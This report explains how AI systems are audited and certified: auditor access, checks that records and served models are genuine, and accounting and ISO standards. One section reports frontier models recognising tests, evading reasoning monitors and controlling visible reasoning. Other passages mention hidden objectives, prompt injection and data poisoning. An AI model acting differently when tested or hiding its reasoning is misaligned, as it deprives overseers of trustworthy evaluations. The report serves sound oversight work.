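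Casper and colleagues suggest that companies may also refuse access because a thorough audit might expose poor performance or careless risk management. Outsiders often can't tell which motive is behind a refusal. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a person with knowledge of past dealings with AI companies says that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. This can lead to arguments and redactions.

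Several arrangements would let an auditor learn more without taking the model away:

- **A structured interface.** The auditor writes a test, the company's servers run it on the model, and only the results come back. The auditor could develop the test on a mock model first. Some results would allow a clever recipient to reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes about particular requests.
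- **A secure enclave.** This is a protected part of a computer chip that shields code and data even from the machine's owner. In principle, the auditor's test and the company's model could meet there, and each side would see only the agreed result. The company would not see the test questions either, so it could not train the model on them.
- **On-site review.** Auditors work in a secure room at the company and take nothing out. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and financial auditors handle secrets under confidentiality agreements and legal penalties. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the audit team should see the most sensitive material. They also suggest using AI to summarise what is too sensitive to share, though the auditor would then need some way to check the summary.

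*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) concludes that measures like these can probably deal with the main risks. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a greater danger to its secrets, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside staff who work within a company for weeks or months, which gives them more access than a visit to a secure room would. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, before release. Many also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't assess by testing the finished model.

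In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI and look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

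This is less access than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees, though it welcomes the choice of evaluators. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that the limits may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

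Reuters reports that companies and evaluators have also discussed having company employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Both measures would protect secrets, but staff may speak less freely with a colleague watching, and skilled evaluators are scarce. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks each company to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

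Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without this explanation, readers could not tell how much weight to give a report that Apollo "found no evidence" of a fault.

### The order of access under EU law

Annex VII of the EU's AI Act sets an order in which notified bodies can ask for access. The body begins with the provider's technical documentation. It must also get full access to the training, validation and testing data where this is relevant and necessary for its task, if appropriate through a remote connection with security safeguards. It can demand more evidence or tests from the provider, and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory.

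The notified body can get access to the model, including its parameters, only if this is necessary to assess conformity and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. The body must give reasons for its request, and the law on trade secrets still applies.

For claims about data or average results, this order fits what Goyal and colleagues found, but it suits concealed faults less well. If the notified body's tests miss a fault, they show no problem, and the body has little basis for arguing that they were insufficient.

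Annex VII does not apply to the CV-screening company, which assesses itself. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can demand the company's documentation and data and, under similar last-resort conditions, its source code. An auditor hired by a customer has no such rights and gets only the access the contract provides.

### Matching access to the claim

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or refute them. This also helps auditors negotiate access, because they can point to a specific claim to explain why a request is necessary. The table gives the minimum access needed to test each claim meaningfully, assuming the material is genuine.

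| Claim | Minimum access | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Last year the system shortlisted women at no less than four-fifths of men's rate | Outside-the-box: scores, cut-offs and recorded sex for all applicants | Individual employers' ratios may be much lower |
| Changing only the name on a CV rarely changes the score by more than ten points | Black-box, with enough queries for the stated rate | The sample may omit some kinds of CV |
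| The company tested every release for bias before customers received it | Outside-the-box: release register, test logs and model hashes | The test may measure the wrong thing |
| The results sent to the auditor came from the inputs the auditor chose | Grey-box: raw scores, and preferably activations | The company may forge the internals too |
| The model refuses harmful requests even without its filters | Black-box access to the model with the filters off | Untried prompts may succeed |
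| Retraining would not bring back a dangerous capability | De facto white-box, including retraining | A better training method may succeed |
| The company removed certain material from the training data | Outside-the-box: the training data | Altered copies may have escaped the search |
| The company monitors all internal use of the model | Outside-the-box: systems, logs and staff, probably on site | Staff may use the model in ways that leave no log |
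| The model has no hidden objective | None is enough to confirm this; the weights and training data together offer the best chance of refuting it | The auditor may not recognise the evidence |

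## How can an auditor check that the records and the model shown are the real ones?

The last section's table of minimum access is based on the assumption that whatever the company hands over is genuine. Brundage and colleagues reserve the highest of their four levels of assurance for audits that can rule out materially significant deception by the audited company, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Even so, auditors can already make an altered record or a substituted model much more likely to be detected. They need different methods to check the records, the model, and the model's behavior during a test.

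### Making changes to a record visible

An auditor can use a cryptographic hash, the kind of code that identified the model files in the Release 31 example, to check whether any record has been altered. If the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. An auditor who received the hash of a test report in October can therefore tell in February whether the report has changed.

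A hash-chained log extends this to a series of records, because each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose an early version of Release 18 failed the CV-screening company's bias test, and the engineers fixed it and tested again. The log might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Result | Hash of the entry before | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
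| 24 | Release 18, first test: 0.78 | 91bd | 4e07 |
| 25 | Release 18, second test: 0.83 | 4e07 | c25a |
| 26 | Release 19: 0.86 | c25a | 1f93 |

If someone later changes 0.78 to 0.81, entry 24 gets a new hash, which no longer matches the 4e07 recorded in entry 25. Correcting entry 25 changes its hash as well, and so on to the end of the log. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the chain protects the records only if somebody outside the company holds a recent hash. If the auditor received 1f93 in May, the auditor can detect any later change to these three entries.

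A trusted timestamp can take the place of an auditor who collects hashes. The company sends the hash to an outside service, which adds the date and signs the result without seeing the log. This helps when the order of events matters. For example, a timestamp on the policy that contains the 0.80 minimum can show that the policy came before the results. But a timestamp shows only that a record existed by a certain date. If the company wrote a log in October and timestamped it the following February, the auditor can't use the timestamp to confirm the October date.

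Companies can also sign their model files with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. If the company had signed each model only after the manager approved it, and customers' software had refused unsigned files, the retrained model in Release 31 could not have reached customers without a new signature. Somebody would probably have asked about the test. The auditor should find out who can use the key. If the build system signs every file automatically, the signature shows where a file came from but not that anyone approved it.

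Signatures can also become less reliable with age, which matters because the AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years. Common signature methods depend on certain problems being hard to solve, such as factoring very large numbers, and a new algorithm or a powerful quantum computer could make them easy. Someone could then forge a signature dated 2026 that an auditor in 2034 could not tell from a real one. The company can use newer signature methods designed to resist quantum computers. It can also timestamp its archive again with a stronger method while the old one is still secure, which shows that the old signatures existed before anyone could forge them.

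### Checking that records are true and complete

A matching hash shows that a record has not changed since the hash was computed, but the record could have been false from the start. If an engineer types 0.83 into the log without running the test, the hash will still match.

To detect fabricated evidence, the auditor looks for other traces the work should have left. A real bias test on 1,200 CVs produces 1,200 scores, an entry in the system that schedules computing jobs, and a small charge on the hosting bill. An invented result usually has none of these. The auditor can also repeat the test on the stored model. It also helps to read the records together. Forty manual reviews with identical comments are a reason to ask questions, although identical-looking reports from an automated test may be normal.

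A chained log cannot reveal an event that nobody logged, so the auditor needs to check it for completeness against a source outside the company's control. Suppose the auditor wants to find every training run of the company's ranking model, because a retrained model needs a new bias test. The company's register lists 22 training runs that used 8,400 processor-hours, but the cloud provider billed for 9,600. Logged test jobs account for 900 of the extra 1,200 hours, which leaves 300 unexplained. Retraining Release 31 on 7 October took 75 processor-hours, so the unexplained hours are enough for four runs of that size, which matches the four releases whose hashes showed that engineers had retrained the model after its test.

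The bills give the auditor reason to ask how the missing hours were used, but they don't prove that the hours went into retraining. The auditor should get the bills directly from the cloud provider and check the company's accounts for payments to any other provider.

A developer that owns its data centres has no such bills. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a developer allocates its computing power, but the developer writes that record itself. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than a hundred researchers and engineers, describes early work on sensors that measure how much power AI chips use. The readings are noisy and show only roughly what the chips are doing, so a company that refuses to show outsiders its code could still accept the sensors. The auditor would then have a figure to compare with the register.

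### Testing whether an interface serves the stated model

An auditor who tests a model through an API, the interface through which software sends it requests, sees only the model's answers. Many companies that buy AI also see only the answers. If the CV-screening company rents the language model that writes its short explanations, its auditor may need to check that the supplier is providing the model named in the contract.

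Some sellers probably do not provide the model they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. At three of the services, they tested 24 endpoints, each sold as a particular model. For 11 of the endpoints, the answers to specially chosen questions did not match the fingerprint of the advertised model, and another three deviated substantially. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84%, while the versions from the three resellers scored about 37%.

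Zhang and colleagues chose popular services, so their results do not give a rate for the whole market. They also caution that answers matching another model's fingerprint support a finding of substitution but do not prove it or establish what the seller intended.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the question into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the interface and to a reference copy of the model, several times each, because language models choose their words partly at random. The auditor then scores how similar any two replies to the same prompt are, by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). The distance between the two sets of replies is

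average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the interface's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. Suppose replies within each set agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, but replies from different sets agree at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the interface's answers differ from the reference model's.

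With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected about three-quarters of the changes Gao and colleagues made. These included hidden watermarks and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. Swapping one model for another was easier to detect. Even in a harder version, the test detected every swap except those within Meta's Llama family, of which it detected about three-quarters.

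Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. The test flagged eleven as different from the weights Meta had published. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would flag one or two of 31 endpoints by chance even if all of them served the published weights, so most of the eleven differences were probably real. Some providers may just have misconfigured their endpoints, but a few endpoints were further from Meta's model than a different model would have been.

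A provider that serves the right model to most customers and a cheaper one to the rest is harder to detect. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), model equality testing fails when the provider substitutes 20% of answers or fewer. Newer tests do better. *API-TAIL* (2026) checks for too many replies that the stated model would be very unlikely to write, after allowing for harmless differences in how providers run it. It detects 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, which costs a few cents and takes a few minutes of computing. All 26 honest endpoints passed the test. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a test that can also distinguish full substitution from a mixture and suggest which model the provider used instead.

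All these tests need genuine samples of the stated model. For an open-weight model, the auditor can download a copy. For a closed one, the auditor has to rely on the developer's official API, and can't use these tests to check the developer itself without a sample from an earlier date. Zhang and colleagues warn that a pass covers only the period of the test, so an auditor could repeat the test at intervals through an ordinary customer account.

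### Re-running past answers

An auditor with a copy of the model can check individual entries in a log. For the CV-screening company, the auditor might pick 200 of last year's applications at random, run them through the stored version of the model, and compare the scores with those in the log. A mismatch means that the records, the model, or both are not what the company said.

Rounding makes large language models harder to check. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the tiny differences in rounding can change a word and then everything after it. An auditor who sees a different answer cannot tell at once whether the model was different. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the rounding follows rules precise enough for software to predict and reproduce it. A verifier could then expect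 exact agreement, but would need the software, the logged inputs and machines able to run the model.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can produce a signed record of what they are running. In the protected mode used for the secure enclaves described in the last section, the chip calculates a hash of the software and model it has loaded and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. An auditor compares this hash with the hash of the model that passed the audit. In measurements Song cites for an Nvidia H100 chip, running in this mode reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 requests running at once and by 15.4% with only one.

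The auditor has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and how they manage their keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current chips give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, so a data centre may also need enclosures that prevent or record tampering. It also says the technology is typically unsuitable for the largest frontier models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

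An attestation describes one machine. If the CV-screening company's supplier has a hundred servers and shows attestations for ten, the auditor knows nothing about the other ninety. The auditor can treat this as another completeness problem by comparing the number of requests the attested machines handled with the number the supplier billed.

### Cryptographic proofs of a model's answers

A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor check which model produced an answer without seeing the model or trusting a chip maker. The company first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it can then provide a proof that the committed model produced this answer from this prompt. "Zero-knowledge" means that the proof reveals nothing else.

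To make the proof, the company's software turns the model's calculation into a huge set of equations in whole numbers and commits to all the intermediate results. The verifier's software then checks random combinations of the equations. If any step is wrong, this check will almost certainly fail.

Until recently, such proofs worked only for fairly small models. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them, and judged that their cost still ruled them out for frontier models. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, an open-source prototype. It can show a customer that nobody, whether an attacker or a routing service trying to save money, replaced the model on the way. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI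 development.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compares FlashProve with Solberg's own system. FlashProve has proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. The proof for one request is about 19 megabytes. By default it covers only one token, the next word after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but applies a looser rule. FlashProve's developers used the proof-checking language Lean to prove the protocol secure, but they have only tested the programs that implement it. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an efficient server takes to read the prompt.

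Solberg's proof system, Sable, covers a whole reply, including the random choice of words and the point at which the model stopped. On one graphics processor, it proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds, for about 6 cents. Proving the text took 41 to 50 times as much work as producing it. The chance that a false proof passes is about 1 in 2^103. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and around 20,000 of them would reveal the model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for auditors of open-weight models, who can also handle proofs of 100 megabytes or more.

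Both systems prove the answers of a converted model, because models normally run on rounded decimal numbers and the proofs need exact whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's conversion differs from the original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. An audit of the original model would therefore not automatically apply to the converted one. The auditor has to test the converted version, and the company has to serve that version to customers.

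### Proving only a sample

Proving a random sample of the calculation takes less work than proving all of it, and each extra check reduces the chance of missing a fault, as it does in tests of a system's behaviour. If a tenth of the calculation is wrong, 20 checks find a fault 88% of the time, and if half is wrong, they miss it about once in a million times. The company has to commit to the whole calculation before it learns which pieces the verifier will check.

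Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, used this approach on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. According to Song, they proved 5 of the calculation's 163 blocks in about 21 minutes. They did this only once, and their prototype does not hide the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks only selected paths through the network. Committing to the calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older system that proves the whole calculation needed 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model.

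Song's own system checks samples of the calculation the server actually ran, so the company doesn't need a converted model. At its default settings, it guarantees only that less than half of the computation departed from the committed model. That would catch a provider that used a smaller model for a whole answer. Lowering the limit to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. Song has produced proofs of full replies only for small models, and for one with 0.6 billion parameters the proof took about 100 times as long as the answer. He suggests that a provider commit to every answer but prove about 1% of them, chosen at random, much as a financial auditor samples invoices.

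Proofs about how a company trained a model are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports tests on models with up to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier developers' models. An auditor who wants to confirm which data or how much computing went into a large model still needs the company's records and something to compare them with.

| Method | What it can show | Cost | Largest model shown | What the auditor must trust |
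|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | The interface's answers resemble the stated model's during the test | Cents to about a dollar | Any model the auditor can query | The reference samples |
| Re-running logged inputs | The stated model gives the logged answers | At least one extra run per answer | Depends on the auditor's machines | The list from which the auditor drew the sample |
| Attested hardware | A particular machine loaded the stated model | 2.9% to 15.4% of throughput on one type of chip | Usually too small for the largest frontier models | The chip maker and the physical security of the site |
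| Full cryptographic proof | The committed model produced the answer, or one token of it | Roughly 40 to 90 times the original computing | 400.7 billion parameters | The cryptography and the proof software |
| Sampled proof | The committed model did most of the work | About 21 minutes for one answer from the largest model | 70 billion parameters, once | The same, and the random choice of samples |

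None of these methods shows that the committed or attested model is the one the auditor examined. To establish that, the auditor has to calculate the hash or commitment from the tested files. Anyone can do this for an open-weight model with Sable, but for a closed model the auditor needs access to the files or has to watch the company do the calculation. The commitment should also cover the filters and instructions used with the model.

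For the CV-screening company, a statistical test of the rented language model and a re-run of some logged applications would probably be enough. Proofs are more useful where the auditor can't access the weights and substituting another model would be serious, as with a frontier model that passed a safety audit.

### When a model recognises a test

Even with genuine records and the right model, an auditor can get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The developer may be honest and as misled as the auditor. Goyal and colleagues mention such models as one reason to study manipulated audits, though in their swapped-response experiment it was the developer who cheated.

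Frontier models increasingly show signs of recognizing tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reports more signs that the model recognized it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Auditors often look in that reasoning for signs of test recognition, such as a remark that a scenario seems artificial. The absence of such a remark is now weaker evidence that the model did not recognize the test.

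Some arithmetic shows how much this can weaken a clean result. Suppose the model treats a share a of real inputs as it treats test inputs, and fails at rate p on those and at rate r on the rest. Its failure rate in use is

a × p + (1 − a) × r

Clean tests limit only p. By the rule of three, 30,000 clean tests put p below 1 in 10,000, but r could still be as high as 1. If a is 98%, the auditor can be sure only that the overall rate is below about 2%, which is 200 times the figure the tests seemed to support. The auditor usually doesn't know a either.

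Auditors can avoid much of the problem of models recognising tests by using real inputs. The CV-screening company's ranking model is probably too simple to recognise a test, but the auditor can remove the doubt by using last year's applications in their original form. Auditors of frontier models often have to simulate the situation instead, because they can't give a model a real chance to attack a hospital's network.

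An auditor can run the same test in more and less realistic versions. If the model behaves worse in the more realistic version, clean results from the less realistic one lose most of their value. If it behaves equally well in both, this is only modest reassurance, because the model may have recognised both as tests. The auditor can also check logs of real use, especially for failures common enough to have occurred already.

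The auditor's report should then describe a clean result as a finding about the model's behaviour in the tests, and state how often the model showed signs of recognising them. If it did so in 10,000 of 30,000 simulated cases, at most 20,000 cases are evidence of how it behaves in use. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 6,700 instead of 1 in 10,000, and even that assumes the model never recognised a test without showing it.

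## How are professional audit and certification standards being adapted to AI?

Most firms that sell AI audits come from accounting or certification. Accountants give an opinion on a claim, while certification bodies decide whether an organisation meets a published standard and issue a certificate if it does. Both professions had rules for this work long before they were asked to examine AI, and they have mostly adapted by adding AI to what they already do. Both approaches leave gaps, because an accountant can give a sound opinion against undemanding criteria, and a company can earn a certificate even if its model treats people badly.

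### Accountants can give an opinion on almost any subject

The IAASB wrote ISAE 3000 as a set of principles for a broad range of subjects, so accountants can use it for AI without amendment. They may accept an engagement if the criteria are suitable and available to readers, if they expect to get the evidence they need, and if the work has a "rational purpose". An engagement may lack a rational purpose if it leaves out most of what readers care about.

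The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) sets similar attestation standards for accountants in the United States. An "examination" gives reasonable assurance and a "review" gives limited assurance. Usually the company first makes a written statement, such as "we tested all forty releases for bias", and the accountant gives an opinion on it. The accountant can also do the measuring, which for the CV-screening company would mean calculating the shortlisting ratio from the applicants' data and reporting the result.

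Suitable criteria don't have to be strict. The opinion would read the same whether the CV-screening company's policy blocked releases with a ratio below 0.50 or below 0.80, so a buyer has to look up the threshold.

The accountant who leads the work must be skilled in assurance and know enough about the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. For AI, that often means hiring an outside expert, such as a machine-learning engineer. Under rules recently added by the international ethics board for accountants, an accountant must assess whether the expert is competent and objective, and may not use the work of one who fails. IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026) explains the small amendments that keep IAASB standards consistent with those rules, and FM magazine's *IAASB proposes amendments related to IESBA standards on external experts* lists ISAE 3000 among the standards affected. Objectivity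 could be hard to establish in AI audits because many of the engineers who best understand a developer's models have worked for that developer or hold its shares.

### Germany's standard for AI systems

Germany's institute of public auditors, the IDW, was one of the first professional bodies to write an assurance standard specifically for AI, IDW PS 861. The draft dates from February 2022, according to Loitz's *Publikationshinweis*, and the final version followed in March 2023. The standard applies the approach of ISAE 3000 to AI systems and is separate from the audit of a company's accounts.

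The company first describes its AI system, covering governance, legal compliance, monitoring, data, the model, the application around it and the computers it runs on. The auditor then assesses the system against criteria in four areas: ethical and legal requirements, traceability, IT security and performance. The auditor can examine only whether the company's measures were suitable on a given date, or also whether they worked over a period.

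This gives the auditor a much better starting point than a general standard does. If the CV-screening company left its training data out of the description, the auditor would immediately notice the omission. But the standard still lets the company set many of the targets. Rödl & Partner's *AI in Business*, which draws on IDW PS 861, advises companies to derive an AI system's objectives from their strategic goals while taking ethics and law into account. A company that wants to fill vacancies quickly might choose a performance target that has little to do with fairness, and the auditor would then have to argue that the ethical criteria require more.

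IDW PS 861 is also older than the EU's AI Act. The audit firm Rödl & Partner (2024) considered the two together in *The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861*, but an opinion under the German standard does not replace the Act's conformity assessment.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

American companies that buy software often ask the seller for a System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 report. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant assesses a service company's controls over security. The company chooses whether the report also covers availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

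According to the accounting firm Cherry Bekaert, a Type 1 report covers the accuracy of the company's system description and the design of its controls at one point in time. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and it lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions found. A buyer who reads it closely could learn, for example, that two of twenty-five former employees kept their passwords for a month.

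Suppose the CV-screening company has a clean Type 2 report for 2026. Its customers have good evidence that the company protected applicants' data. If the report includes processing integrity, they also know that the system handled CVs completely and accurately, as the company specified. But a system can process every CV as specified and still mark down warehouse applicants over fifty, and the usual criteria don't require the auditor to look at who gets shortlisted.

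If the company rents a language model, it can also exclude the supplier's controls from the report. Accountants call this the carve-out method. The report must disclose the exclusion, but a buyer who reads only the opinion may assume that the report covers the whole product.

### The AICPA's changes in 2026

The AICPA proposed three sets of changes this year. The first concerns the attestation standards, which govern every SOC 2 examination. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board voted in February to consult on an update, which it expects to adopt in 2027 (AICPA, 2026). The announcement lists sustainability, digital assets, cybersecurity and governance as areas where clients want more assurance, but does not mention AI. The draft could still affect AI audits indirectly. In *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, Bright Defense, which sells compliance services, expects auditors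 to pay more attention to whether evidence is complete and reliable, though the final text may differ.

In October, the AICPA published a draft of new Trust Services Criteria, the criteria for SOC 2 examinations. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists the draft's new points on AI governance, monitoring of models, training data, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions. Others cover prompt manipulation, in which someone gives a model text designed to change its behaviour, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027.

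The additions are "points of focus", things to consider when meeting a criterion. For example, a criterion might require a company to detect changes that could harm its system, and a related point of focus might be whether a model's outputs have drifted. Under the current criteria, a company can meet a criterion without addressing every point of focus. If the new criteria keep this rule, a company could receive a clean SOC 2 report without monitoring its model as the draft describes, provided its other controls met the criterion.

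The new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies could adopt them sooner. For many companies, the first report to use them would probably cover 2028 and reach buyers in early 2029.

The third draft appeared in November. It would update the rules on how a company describes its system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). These rules matter for AI because the description determines what the reader thinks the auditor examined. The current rules already require a company to describe its software, its data, serious incidents and, in a Type 2 report, significant changes during the period. Read strictly, they would make the CV-screening company disclose that it replaced its ranking model in May, but a looser reading would let it write that it "regularly improves its algorithms".

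### AIUC-1 and the testing of AI agents

None of these drafts would make a SOC 2 examination test how a model behaves, but a product that the AICPA announced in October with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) includes such tests. AIUC is a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The joint product combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The product is still in a pilot, and Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, expects a full launch in early 2027.

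The AIUC-1 standard dates from 2025 and has more than fifty controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Some controls require documents and others require tests. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a company must have third parties test its system at least every three months for harmful outputs, including bias, deception and high-risk advice. Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells these audits, says the auditor must review production code, settings and logs.

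An AIUC-1 assessment takes most companies four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). Sigman works at Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited to do the audits. AIUC staff first look for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and help close them. AIUC then tests the agent with realistic attacks, for example by trying to make it leak data or use a tool without permission. Finally, an accredited auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard.

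The accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its own agents had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. It did not say how many the agent failed. Even if the agent had passed all 900 and the tests were typical of real use, the rule of three would show only that its failure rate was below about 1 in 300. The tests also covered several kinds of fault, so fewer applied to each. If 225 were prompt-injection attacks, which use hidden instructions to try to take over the agent, and none succeeded, the same rule would put the success rate of such attacks below about 1 in 75. The real rate could be higher, because attackers don't choose their methods at random.

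AIUC has an unusual number of roles. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this arrangement with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings. According to Sigman, AIUC also helps companies fix gaps before it tests them. International rules prohibit bodies that certify management systems from offering that kind of consultancy.

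AIUC's founders answer that they have a reason to be strict because their insurance business loses money when a certified agent causes damage. This argument has some force for a data leak that leads to a large claim, but much less for harms that nobody claims for. If an agent wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant may never find out, and the insurer would then pay nothing.

AIUC-1 also does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides which products, tools and data the audit covers. The CV-screening company might submit the language model that writes short explanations and leave out the ranking model that decides who gets an interview. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions and tools the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the yearly audit.

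### Work by the IAASB and national accounting bodies

Much of what accounting bodies publish about AI concerns accountants' own use of it. IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) reports on eight meetings in late 2025, where more than 240 participants discussed the opportunities and problems of using AI in audits. One of the board's current projects aims to help firms apply quality-control standards to new technology, according to IAASB (2026). *Fragen und Antworten zum Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz in der WP-Praxis* (2026), from Germany's chamber of public auditors (WPK), answers questions about where auditors can use AI and what the risks are. An AICPA practice aid covers both audit firms' use of AI and their clients' use of it in financial reporting.

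This work is relevant to audits of AI when the auditor uses AI as a tool, such as an LLM judge, because the audit firm needs a rule requiring someone to check the judge's answers. But it doesn't help the auditor choose criteria for the CV-screening system itself.

The IAASB may do more on AI assurance later. Its work plan, updated in March 2026, added a project on "Other Subject Matter-Specific Assurance Engagements", which is at the information-gathering stage. Accounting firms are already offering AI assurance. PwC UK (2025) launched formal assurance over AI controls in July 2025, which it described as distinct from its advisory work on AI risks.

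### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Certification bodies have their own standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures that an organisation uses to manage its AI.

The standard works as a cycle. The organisation decides which activities the management system covers, and senior managers adopt a policy and assign responsibilities. Staff identify risks, decide how to treat them, and assess how each AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. They then carry out the plans, measure the results, run internal audits and correct any problems. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and suppliers. The organisation may omit a control if it can justify this.

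A certification audit has two stages. The auditors first read the documents to see whether the organisation is ready, and then check a sample of its work. At the CV-screening company, they might ask for the impact assessment of Release 31, interview the engineer responsible and look for evidence that the company acted on the risks it found. A serious failure to meet a requirement, called a major nonconformity, blocks the certificate until the company corrects it. For a minor nonconformity, the company normally needs only an acceptable plan to correct it. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year.

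Buyers learn less from this certification than from a SOC 2 Type 2 report, because they usually see only the certificate, which does not list minor nonconformities. The certificate does state the scope, which buyers should read carefully because a company with ten AI products may have certified the management of only one.

### Who checks the certifiers?

Certification bodies follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers impartiality, competence and the two-stage audit. In July 2025, ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006 for bodies that certify AI management systems. It specifies what the audit team must know about AI and how to calculate the time an audit needs. Without a rule on time, certifiers could win clients by offering much shorter audits than their competitors.

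An accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in Britain, decides whether a certifier meets these standards. Its assessors read the certifier's procedures, visit its offices and watch its auditors at work with a client. They return at intervals and can suspend or withdraw accreditation. Accreditation bodies also assess one another under international agreements, so a buyer in Germany can rely on a certificate from an American certifier.

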